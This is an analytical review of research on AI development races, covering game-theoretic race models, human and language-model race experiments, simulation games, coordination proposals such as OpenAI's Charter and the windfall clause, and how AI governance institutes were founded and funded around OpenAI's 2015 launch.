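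*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, also gave rivalry between states as the reason for its model, since the great powers seemed to be entering a period of greater competition over technologies such as AI. The model examines when a state will use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard takes this risk only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarised the results as showing that a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when enmity is high. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a larger lead never makes the race more dangerous. Critics of OpenAI whose argument depended on the value of DeepMind's lead were therefore relying on one of several possible models.

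### The models of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 economists were studying competition between companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, presented the paper as help for policymakers facing a "now plausible race to truly intelligent AI". That rationale has more to do with the state of the technology in 2026 than with anything OpenAI announced in 2015.

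In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed, which increases the risk that AGI will be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

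The distinction between dividing resources and adding them matters for OpenAI, which competed with DeepMind for a small group of scientists but also brought new money into the field. Competing for the same scientists looks like dividing a fixed pool. New money is harder to classify, because it could raise or lower risk. The 2013 model leaves out resources, so it does not distinguish between a team that hires its rival's staff and one that trains its own.

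Other recent models explain why firms might race even if they take the risk of disaster seriously. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players decide when to deploy a dangerous technology. A disaster would harm both of them whoever caused it, so a player that expects its rival to deploy gains little protection by waiting, and gives up the prize. Even a player that counts its own full loss deploys too early, because it ignores its rival's equal loss. Verifying what rivals are doing slows the race during development but can make the final stage less stable.

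*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the tendency of competing firms to spend too little on safety as a familiar result, and aims to measure how much each cause contributes to the racing. It also summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This is another reason to doubt that secrecy is safer, because the 2013 model has only one round, so rivals cannot reward each other's restraint.

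None of the race models described so far lets a developer choose whether to be open. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) believed their model, in *Why Open Source?*, was the first to include this choice explicitly, though they acknowledged that a 2025 model by Young had a comparable option to share resources. They built it because AI developers were making different choices about openness, and they wanted to know when each choice was rational. They also thought that policies such as the European Union's exemptions for open-source AI paid too little attention to a developer's position in the race.

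In their model, a developer that opens its AI makes progress with outside help, but so do its rivals. Each developer cares about how it compares with its best competitor. Suppose the leader is at 100 and a laggard is at 60. If the laggard opens its AI, gains 5 and helps the leader by 2, the gap shrinks from 40 to 37. If the leader opens its AI, gains 5 and helps the laggard by 8, the gap also shrinks to 37, which is bad for the leader. These numbers are invented, but Mladenovic and colleagues thought it realistic that a weak developer's work would do little to help those far ahead, and that openness would therefore appeal most to laggards.

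This fits OpenAI, which was open when it was behind and became more closed as it advanced. The model also counts better recruitment among the benefits of openness, which was Sutskever's private reason for sharing everything in 2016. It can help explain OpenAI's policy, but it leaves out safety, so it can't be used to judge whether the policy was dangerous.

The date of this model is some evidence against the view that OpenAI's launch caused much of the research on races. If it had, the launch's most unusual feature, a public commitment to openness, would probably have appeared early in formal models. Bostrom discussed openness in prose within months, but modellers spent the next ten years mainly on regulation, information and rivalry between states. The reasons they gave were the general excitement about AI, competition between great powers and, by 2026, the prospect that AGI might be near.

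### An experiment with people

The Future of Life Institute, which had used Musk's money for AI safety grants in 2015, later helped fund an experiment on how people behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

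The participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more points each round, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

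The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback and kept their points from the rounds.

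Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, and the results did not support them. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (A figure caption states the reverse, but the test results and the regression both point this way.)

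The paper's main claims come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. Among people who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The regression they had planned accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game. In it, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore have come from differences between pairs.

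The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those in the lead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The rules also made choosing Unsafe less risky for players who were behind, because those who failed to catch up never faced a setback.

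The experiment could not measure the effect of a new competitor because every participant had exactly one rival. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas in the 2013 model a disaster caused by the winner harms everyone. The participants were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, playing a short game for small stakes. Their choices are some evidence that people respond to a reckless rival by taking more risks themselves, but not that a laboratory with a safety team, investors and a reputation would do the same.

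### Language models as players

A second group that included both experimenters repeated the game with AI players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in races with two to five competitors. Some models became more reckless in larger groups and others did not, and their choices also depended on the personalities the researchers had assigned to them.

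Pham and colleagues first checked whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs, and rewording the game could change their later choices. A model that chooses Unsafe may therefore have misread its position. The researchers limited their conclusions to the models and instructions they had tested, and the results are weak evidence of how companies would respond to another rival.

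### Forty-three simulation games

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of very powerful AI, provides less controlled evidence. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page at FHI and Shahar Avin at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tested its first version in July 2017, nineteen months after OpenAI's launch. Players form four teams, two representing states and two technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, some of which they can keep secret.

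*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, a race between the companies "almost always" developed. When research was secret, teams spied on one another and stole it. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it less priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so there was rarely one clear winner.

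At least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge makes their decisions more informative than those of random volunteers, but many of them came from groups that already worried about AI races. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members take a strong interest in AI risk.

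The findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and helped write the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They did not report how many races "almost always" meant, or systematically compare games with open and secret research. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes the racing itself unsurprising. It is more informative that experienced players found it difficult to stop the companies.

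The designers had originally expected talented researchers to gather at whichever laboratory was ahead, as they saw happening at DeepMind in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in the paper that the rise of competitors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had challenged the idea that one laboratory would take everything. This is a small piece of evidence that OpenAI's success affected how researchers thought about races, though only years after its launch.

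### From players to laboratories

All the models of safety described here assume a conflict between speed and precaution. They can show what follows from that conflict, but not how severe it is. If customers reward safe products, as Brundage suggested in 2015, a competitor could make a laboratory more careful, and a model that subtracts safety from performance would give the wrong answer.

The models also treat each developer as a single player with one attitude to its rivals. OpenAI's emails show that this can be misleading. Musk and Brockman would have given enmity, *e*, different values, and the laboratory's behaviour depended partly on which of them prevailed. When Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI's enmity may have changed even though the number of competitors stayed the same.

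The 2013 model fixes the number of teams before the race begins. One can compare two teams with three, but the model cannot represent a launch that encourages a fourth team to enter or persuades a government to start its own project. The 2017 LessWrong essay had raised concerns about further competitors of this kind. To find out whether OpenAI made DeepMind less careful, one would need to know how much work DeepMind put into safety before and after December 2015, and how close a competitor it thought OpenAI was.

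## Research on coordination and the reasons it gave, 2017 to 2020

Developers in the 2013 race model can choose how careful to be but cannot make agreements. From 2017, researchers looked for norms, promises and institutions that would let rivals slow down together. Their work is good evidence of what worried them, because they had to have some competitors in mind when they looked for ways to make competitors cooperate.

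In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California and drew up a list of principles for AI. Under the principle on "race avoidance", all teams developing AI should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. A laboratory that openly ignored this might lose the respect of other researchers and find them harder to hire. But the principle does not define the standards or make anyone responsible for checking that teams meet them, and outsiders can rarely see corner-cutting inside a laboratory.

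In January 2017, Hassabis also said he wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety. Dafoe quoted him in *Governing the AI Revolution*, slides for a talk to machine-learning researchers. Hassabis expected coordination to be hard once national governments were involved, and a few slides later Dafoe showed the cover of a report on how China was acquiring American technology. Hassabis had complained to Musk a year earlier about the openness of OpenAI, a rival, but here both he and Dafoe were considering states as well as laboratories.

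Bostrom's slides from the same month do not name OpenAI, but they are closer to the argument about it. Their main example of a governance problem is openness. Bostrom guessed that the leading developer might be a couple of years ahead if laboratories shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and not ahead at all if they shared everything.

### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda for the new field. He finished the first draft in July 2017, the month China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and released a full version in August 2018. His case for the research rested mainly on the technology, and OpenAI's launch was not among his reasons. He wrote that AI experts saw roughly a 10% chance that AI would radically change welfare, wealth or power within a decade, and a 25% chance within two decades. He also argued that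 leaders of governments and firms were asking for advice, while scholars were paying almost no attention.

Dafoe defined a technology race as a contest in which being ahead of the others brings large gains. He thought competitors in a race might sacrifice transparency and democracy as well as safety. If preventing a catastrophe adds 1–10% to the cost of an AI system, developers may well pay it even while competing. If it more than doubles the cost, only a much stronger agreement will hold. A race also takes away time for safety work. Dafoe described a view that making a finished system safe would not be hard for a developer that had two years to work on it, but would be almost impossible for one that did not.

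He wrote of "firms and countries" racing, but he mostly had countries in mind. He discussed races in a chapter on international security, where he compared them with the nuclear arms race and asked what might provoke one. He thought the closest thing so far to a "Sputnik moment" was DeepMind's program winning at Go, though mainly for people in China, Japan, South Korea and other places where Go is esteemed. Companies are more prominent in his opening scenario, in which a leading laboratory realises that a big push could give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months. He listed OpenAI and DeepMind together among organisations working on safety, and did not describe them as rivals.

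OpenAI was nevertheless close to the project. Dafoe gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, and to Karnofsky, who was on its board. They could have told him about competition between laboratories, and if they did, he still chose to write mainly about states.

Little of the agenda is about openness, which had divided people after the launch. Dafoe noted that most basic AI research was public, and thought that if a close race was more dangerous, leading developers should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. He cited Bostrom and Krakovna on ways to close research. But he thought researchers still had to establish whether a close race was more dangerous, and pointed to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

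Dafoe wrote that an agreement to end a race is more likely when the parties see a strong shared interest in it, trust each other in other matters, agree on what compliance means, and can verify it quickly. It also helps if each party would lose little when another broke the agreement and would gain little by breaking it. He thought AI fell short on most of these conditions, since software is hard to inspect and a party that cheated might gain a great deal. He was more hopeful about shared interest, if people came to fear a catastrophe, and about trust, since relations between China and the West were better than those between rivals in earlier arms races.

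International agencies could improve some of these conditions. Dafoe considered four models, each more powerful than the last:

- An agency that only writes safety standards would let everyone know what counts as compliance.
- One that also inspects developers and rules on violations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would let states punish cheats.
- A stronger agency could enforce the rules itself.
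- The strongest would develop the dangerous technology itself and have a monopoly on it, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

A more powerful agency reduces how much rivals must trust each other, but it requires great powers to give up more. The 1946 plan failed after the Soviet Union opposed it. Dafoe also asked how to keep a powerful agency from becoming tyrannical. He recommended the standards-writing agency as feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, but it would do the least to change what a developer gains by cheating.

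### The danger of calling it a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers in Cambridge, thought that talking about a race could do harm. In their 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", they distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race, and of somebody winning one. Rhetoric can turn into a real race because a government that thinks its rival is rushing has a reason to rush too, and the rival then takes this as proof that the race is real.

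Their remedy was to describe AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone, and they wanted AI researchers to help spread that description. This could reduce the suspicion that makes competitors cut corners, but it does not change what the winner gains, so it helps less when competitors really are racing than when they are mistaken about each other. The argument also applies to some of OpenAI's critics. If race talk is dangerous, then Alexander's story about Dr. Amoral and the LessWrong essay of 2017 may have added a little to the danger they described.

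Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned both kinds of competitor: industrial laboratories bidding for a small pool of researchers, a description that fits OpenAI and DeepMind well, and states such as China that had announced plans to lead in AI. Some later authors took their advice about language. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack mostly wrote "competition" instead of "race" for this reason, though they could not avoid "race" when they discussed the 2013 model.

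### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, three months after Brockman had told Musk that it would not matter who won if everyone died. OpenAI wrote that it worried about a competitive race in the last stages of AGI development, without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with it and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but typically act when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

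The 2013 model shows what such a promise could achieve. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. As an invented example, suppose enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 0.2 above OpenAI's and 0.7 above a third laboratory's. The leader's safety is 0.2 while OpenAI competes. If OpenAI drops out, the third laboratory becomes the closest rival and the leader's safety rises to 0.7, or to 0.8 if OpenAI's help also adds 0.1 to the leader's capability. But the leader has to believe the promise in advance, or it will keep cutting corners to stay ahead of OpenAI.

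There were good reasons to doubt OpenAI's promise to step aside and help a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI. OpenAI would decide for itself which projects were safety-conscious. DeepMind was the project most likely to need its help but might not have qualified, since Brockman and Sutskever had written in September 2017 that they feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. The leading project would also have to reveal how close it was to AGI, and nobody knew how to estimate the chance of building AGI within two years. If two laboratories had made the same promise and each thought the other careless, neither would have stepped aside.

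Until then OpenAI meant to keep competing. It said in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, while sharing more research on safety, policy and standards. Sutskever had privately planned this change in 2016, and the Charter made it official policy.

By 2026 it was unclear whether OpenAI still stood by its most unusual commitment, the promise to step aside. On 26 April Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of what guided the company. Euronews (2026) reported that the promise was missing from it. In June OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that five principles from Altman's statement guided its work. Yet in August OpenAI still had the Charter, including the promise, on its website. Given this inconsistency, a rival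 could hardly count on OpenAI's help.

That April, according to Euronews, Altman wrote on his personal blog that AGI had a "ring of power" that made people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that no one had the ring. Musk had used the same image against DeepMind in 2015. This view is hard to reconcile with the Charter's promise, because if the main danger is one organisation having all the power, helping the leader finish first looks like a mistake.

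On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of restraint in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and they suggested a starting point for shared safety standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI could have acted alone under the Charter, but the new proposal leaves all the competitors in the race and depends on their agreeing to its rules. It therefore faces the problems of definition and checking that Dafoe listed in 2018.

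### Cooperation between companies

In "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. They did not expect existing competition law to solve the problem on its own. Bova and colleagues credit them with identifying the legal and economic incentives behind the problem and comparing AI with other industries.

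Suppose two companies earn 3 each if both pay for safety and 1 each if neither does. If only one pays, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. Each company does better by skimping, whatever the other does, so both skimp and earn 1 instead of 3. Askell and her co-authors looked for changes that would make cooperation more attractive, such as more trust, larger shared gains, and smaller rewards for taking advantage of a careful rival. If customers or regulators cut the reward for skimping alone from 4 to 2, a company that expects its rival to be careful will be careful too, because 3 is more than 2. But a company that expects its rival to skimp will still skimp, because 1 is more than 0. A cut of this size therefore works only if the companies also trust each other.

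"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) suggested building trust by correcting false beliefs about competitors, working together on shared research problems, and opening more of AI development to oversight. The main weakness of this approach is that companies have to let others see what they are doing, and keeping methods secret is often worth money. Companies can also cooperate on easy problems while still racing on the work that matters most.

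The paper is one example of OpenAI's influence. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Hadfield advised it. Brundage had raised the question of cooperation between companies in his review of Bostrom's book, before OpenAI existed, and OpenAI later employed him while he worked on an answer.

### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. A company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing, so the best time to ask is before anyone knows who will win. Dafoe had similarly suggested in his 2018 agenda that it might be possible to commit to redistributing future wealth while its owners were still unknown. O'Keefe's group was mainly concerned with sharing the benefits fairly. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the 2013 model to test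 whether it would also make a race safer.

In their version the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize. Companies may not value the donations as much as money they keep, so the model includes a "donation enmity" *d*, which runs from 0 (just as good) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 − *td*. A loser gets the same benefit from the donations as the winner does, so the only difference between them comes from the share that the winner keeps. That difference is *e*(1 − *t*), where *e* is ordinary enmity. Dividing it by the value of winning gives the enmity that now drives the race:

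*e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*).

The table shows what happens as the companies pledge more, assuming that capabilities are public, the leader is 0.3 ahead, *e* is 1 and *d* is 0.2. These numbers are invented.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected value | Rival's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Half | 0.56 | 54% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
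| Four-fifths | 0.24 | 100% | 0.84 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the leader gives away four-fifths of its profits and is still much better off, because it no longer runs a 70% risk of losing everything. Bova and colleagues found that before a clear leader emerges, a well-designed clause can often guarantee full safety and leave every company better off. Companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities.

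A company might prefer to let its rivals sign while it stays out and benefits from the safer race. To prevent this, the model's clause takes effect only if every competitor has joined. That removes the temptation to stay out, but it lets a single company block the arrangement. A well-funded newcomer, such as OpenAI in 2015, would have to sign too.

The clause also depends on the winner keeping its promise, and O'Keefe's group had recognised that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues replied that companies would have a strong incentive to find a binding form of promise, but one may not exist. If companies see no value in the donations, the clause has no effect on the race, because they would mind a rival winning as much as before. It also does little to reduce fear of a rival's power. OpenAI's founders worried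 that Hassabis would control AGI, and a promise to donate DeepMind's profits would not have reassured them much.

### Companies or countries

These authors did not cite OpenAI's launch as an event that demanded a response. The Asilomar principle covers any team. Dafoe wrote mainly about states, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about both states and laboratories. The Charter, the paper by Askell and her co-authors, and the windfall clause are about companies in general. OpenAI did not name DeepMind, any other rival, or any country in the Charter. Bova and colleagues started from earlier race models, not from the conduct of a particular laboratory.

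Dafoe began drafting his research agenda within two years of OpenAI's launch, and he gave far more space in it to international competition than to openness. This suggests that the launch did not cause most of the research on coordination, which would otherwise probably have focused on laboratories and openness.

The lack of references to OpenAI is only moderate evidence, however. Authors who want an idea to last often avoid naming companies, and those who hope to advise several laboratories have a reason not to single one out. The two kinds of race also overlap, since states compete partly through their companies. A scholar who first worried about OpenAI and DeepMind could reasonably have decided that the race between the United States and China mattered more.

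OpenAI influenced this research more through the work of its staff and associates than through the news of its founding. Its staff wrote the Charter and much of the research on cooperation between companies, and people close to it helped Dafoe with his agenda. Rivalry between states probably did more than OpenAI to prompt the early work on treaties and international agencies. The work on companies owes more to OpenAI, though Brundage was interested in the subject before the laboratory existed.

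### The same arguments in 2026

By October 2026 scholars were applying these ideas largely to the United States and China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warned that a country racing to superintelligence could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. They cited the 2013 model to support their concern that competition would lead programmers to loosen restraints. They also cited Bostrom's paper on openness to support their warning that developers who abandon safety may finish first, although his paper was about what laboratories should publish.

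Their argument about rhetoric closely resembles that of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They thought China did not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if Americans kept describing a race. They quoted a 2026 chapter by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In their account, technology companies did much of the lobbying. The companies therefore appear to be less competitors in need of an agreement than lobbyists with an interest in making governments race.

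Rendall and colleagues also disputed the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety. Bostrom had made a similar argument about a leading laboratory, and the 2017 LessWrong essay had made one about DeepMind. Rendall and colleagues objected that the American government had shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, so it might not use a lead that way. They added that China might attack before the lead was complete, and that a monopoly could help a dictator within the United States. LessWrong readers had raised similar doubts about trusting Google with a monopoly.

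They put more hope in shared safety research than in an international monopoly on AI, which they thought would meet the same obstacles as the plans for atomic energy. A country could even start sharing on its own, as the United States did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of its weapons. A state that learned how to align superintelligence would have the same reason to tell its rivals. But using those devices did not set a country back in the arms race. If a safety method slows an AI project down, a rival may decide not to use it even after learning about it.

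## When the institutions were founded and what participants recall

Elon Musk paid for research on AI policy before he helped found OpenAI. How much of this work could have been a response to OpenAI depends on when the research centre he supported and the groups that grew out of it began, and when they received the grants that kept them going. The people involved have also explained why they took up the work, some at the time and others after OpenAI became famous.

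### The centre that came before OpenAI

After its Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute invited applications for grants funded by Elon Musk. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute wanted to fund both research projects and new centres focused on policy and forecasting, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 of its own. By the end of March, applicants had requested about $100 million, the institute reported in *AI grant results* (2015). It asked roughly the strongest quarter for full proposals by 17 May.

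One proposal was for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre under Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Their summary, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, outlined a plan to develop policies that governments, industry leaders and others could adopt to make advanced AI safer and more beneficial. They worried about irresponsible governments as well as the power of the technology itself. Policy on nuclear fission and other powerful technologies had often come after the technology was in use. Safety strategies for AI might take decades to put in place, so the two wanted to start before superhuman AI was feasible.

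The institute announced the winners on 1 July 2015. The centre received $1.5 million, the only grant for a centre in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It was also the largest grant of the programme, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, and made up most of the $1.8 million that Sandberg counted for FHI researchers in that round. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

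Full proposals were due eight days before Altman emailed Musk about starting a laboratory, so the applicants cannot have been responding even to rumours of OpenAI. But they may have been responding to competition between companies. The July announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), opens with the "rapid industry investment" in smarter AI.

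Later accounts disagree about when the Leverhulme Centre began. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, dates it to 2015, and Sandberg dates it to 2016. Kumar's profile is dated September 2016 but mentions events of 2018, and Sandberg, writing in 2024, also put the Puerto Rico conference a year too late in a photo caption. Records from 2015 resolve most of the disagreement. The centre won its grant in July of that year, and CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), dated 3 December, calls it "recently funded". It had leaders by the end of 2015 and was hiring its first fellows when OpenAI launched, but its first papers did not appear until April 2016.

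Bostrom's paper on openness was one of those first publications. Kumar lists it as covering subjects from the grant application, including race dynamics and the choice between a singleton and a world with several powers. Grant holders like to show that they did what they promised, so the match may be looser than it looks. But even if OpenAI gave Bostrom his topic, he already had a grant to study the wider subject. At the same centre, the philosopher Toby Ord was drafting a paper suggesting that rational competitors would have strong reasons to avoid an AI arms race.

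### From Yale to Oxford

The same centre helped to start the field's best-known institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate at FHI, was working with Dafoe, then a Yale professor, to set up a research group on the global politics of AI. GovAI counts this 2016 Yale group as its earliest predecessor. The Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017, and Dafoe founded GovAI itself in 2018. It left the university in 2021. Kumar says the Oxford programme evolved from Bostrom's strategic centre, which would trace GovAI back to a grant made before OpenAI's launch.

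| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference; Musk announces $10 million for research |
| 17 May 2015 | Deadline for full grant proposals |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman emails Musk about an AI laboratory |
| 1 July 2015 | Strategic AI centre wins $1.5 million |
| 3 December 2015 | Cambridge announces the Leverhulme Centre |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI launches |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the human champion at Go |
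| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority |
| 2016 | Dafoe's research group begins at Yale |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy publishes its reasons for grants of $30 million to OpenAI and £1.6 million to FHI |
| July 2017 | China publishes its plan to lead the world in AI |
| 2017 | Governance of AI Program begins at Oxford |
| 2018 | Dafoe founds GovAI; FHI announces up to £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy |

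Most of the new groups and most of the money came after OpenAI's launch, which is consistent with the launch having caused the growth, but jobs start some time after the decision to create them. When the Leverhulme Centre won its funding, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* (2015) that he expected research posts to begin in April 2017, and Cambridge planned to hire an AI policy researcher in the spring of 2016. A count of staff would therefore show growth in 2016 and 2017 that the universities had planned before OpenAI was known outside its own circle.

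Governance research also grew more slowly than the £13.3 million grant suggests. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that it would receive £6 million up front and that the rest would depend on how many people it hired. The money was also for AI safety, biosecurity and a training programme for young researchers. Open Philanthropy did name the Governance of AI Program as one of the main beneficiaries, and its smaller 2017 grant had already paid for part of that programme. But Sandberg recalled that much of the 2018 grant remained unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty was slow to hire and later stopped hiring.

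### Why Open Philanthropy paid

Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. He was concerned with AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. In a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of such AI being developed within 20 years at 10% or more.

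Karnofsky had long considered the subject important and neglected, but his main doubt was whether anyone could do useful work on it so early. He changed his mind because he came to think transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and because conversations with researchers persuaded him that some technical problems were ready to work on. He was more tentative about policy. He wanted institutions to work out how governments, companies and researchers should react to various scenarios, but feared that people paid to discuss misuse would try to attract attention and bring on premature regulation. In the end he thought the subject was already getting so much attention that careful analysis would help, even if it only argued against regulating yet.

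Karnofsky mentioned racing in one sentence, as a reason institutions might not take enough precautions. He discussed OpenAI separately, in connection with funding. Musk, the main donor to the 2015 grants, was now putting his time and a good deal of money into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. OpenAI's launch may therefore have helped the rest of the field by leaving a funding gap for Open Philanthropy to fill. This is one of the few places where a funder connected OpenAI's existence to the case for giving. The effect was probably small, since Karnofsky had considered the field neglected long before Musk turned to OpenAI.

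By 2017 Open Philanthropy was separating two kinds of AI risk. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) distinguished misalignment from strategic risks, which depend on how powerful groups react to advanced AI. Races are a strategic risk. But when Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its £1.6 million grant to FHI, it did not mention races or OpenAI. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He also valued FHI's technical work with DeepMind, but he worried, among other things, that much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom alone and that the institute had little policy experience.

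Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was about fifteen times as large. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's initial emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure. It listed Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?" among its sources, so the field's largest funder knew about the argument over the launch. By March 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement with OpenAI.

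Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain influence. It wanted a close relationship with a laboratory at the forefront of AI that was trying to build transformative systems, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. If such systems arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only studied the risks. As a board member, Karnofsky would encourage alignment research and "intensive analysis" of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring OpenAI closer to FHI. OpenAI therefore gave Open Philanthropy another reason to want policy research and a place to have it done.

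Open Philanthropy's page about the grant did not discuss whether the money might intensify a race between OpenAI and DeepMind, which was the main complaint on LessWrong that year. People at Open Philanthropy may still have worried about it. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, and Open Philanthropy warned that it could not easily explain its full thinking about the size of the grant. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. People with such close ties had reasons to raise any doubts privately.

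### What Dafoe and Brundage said

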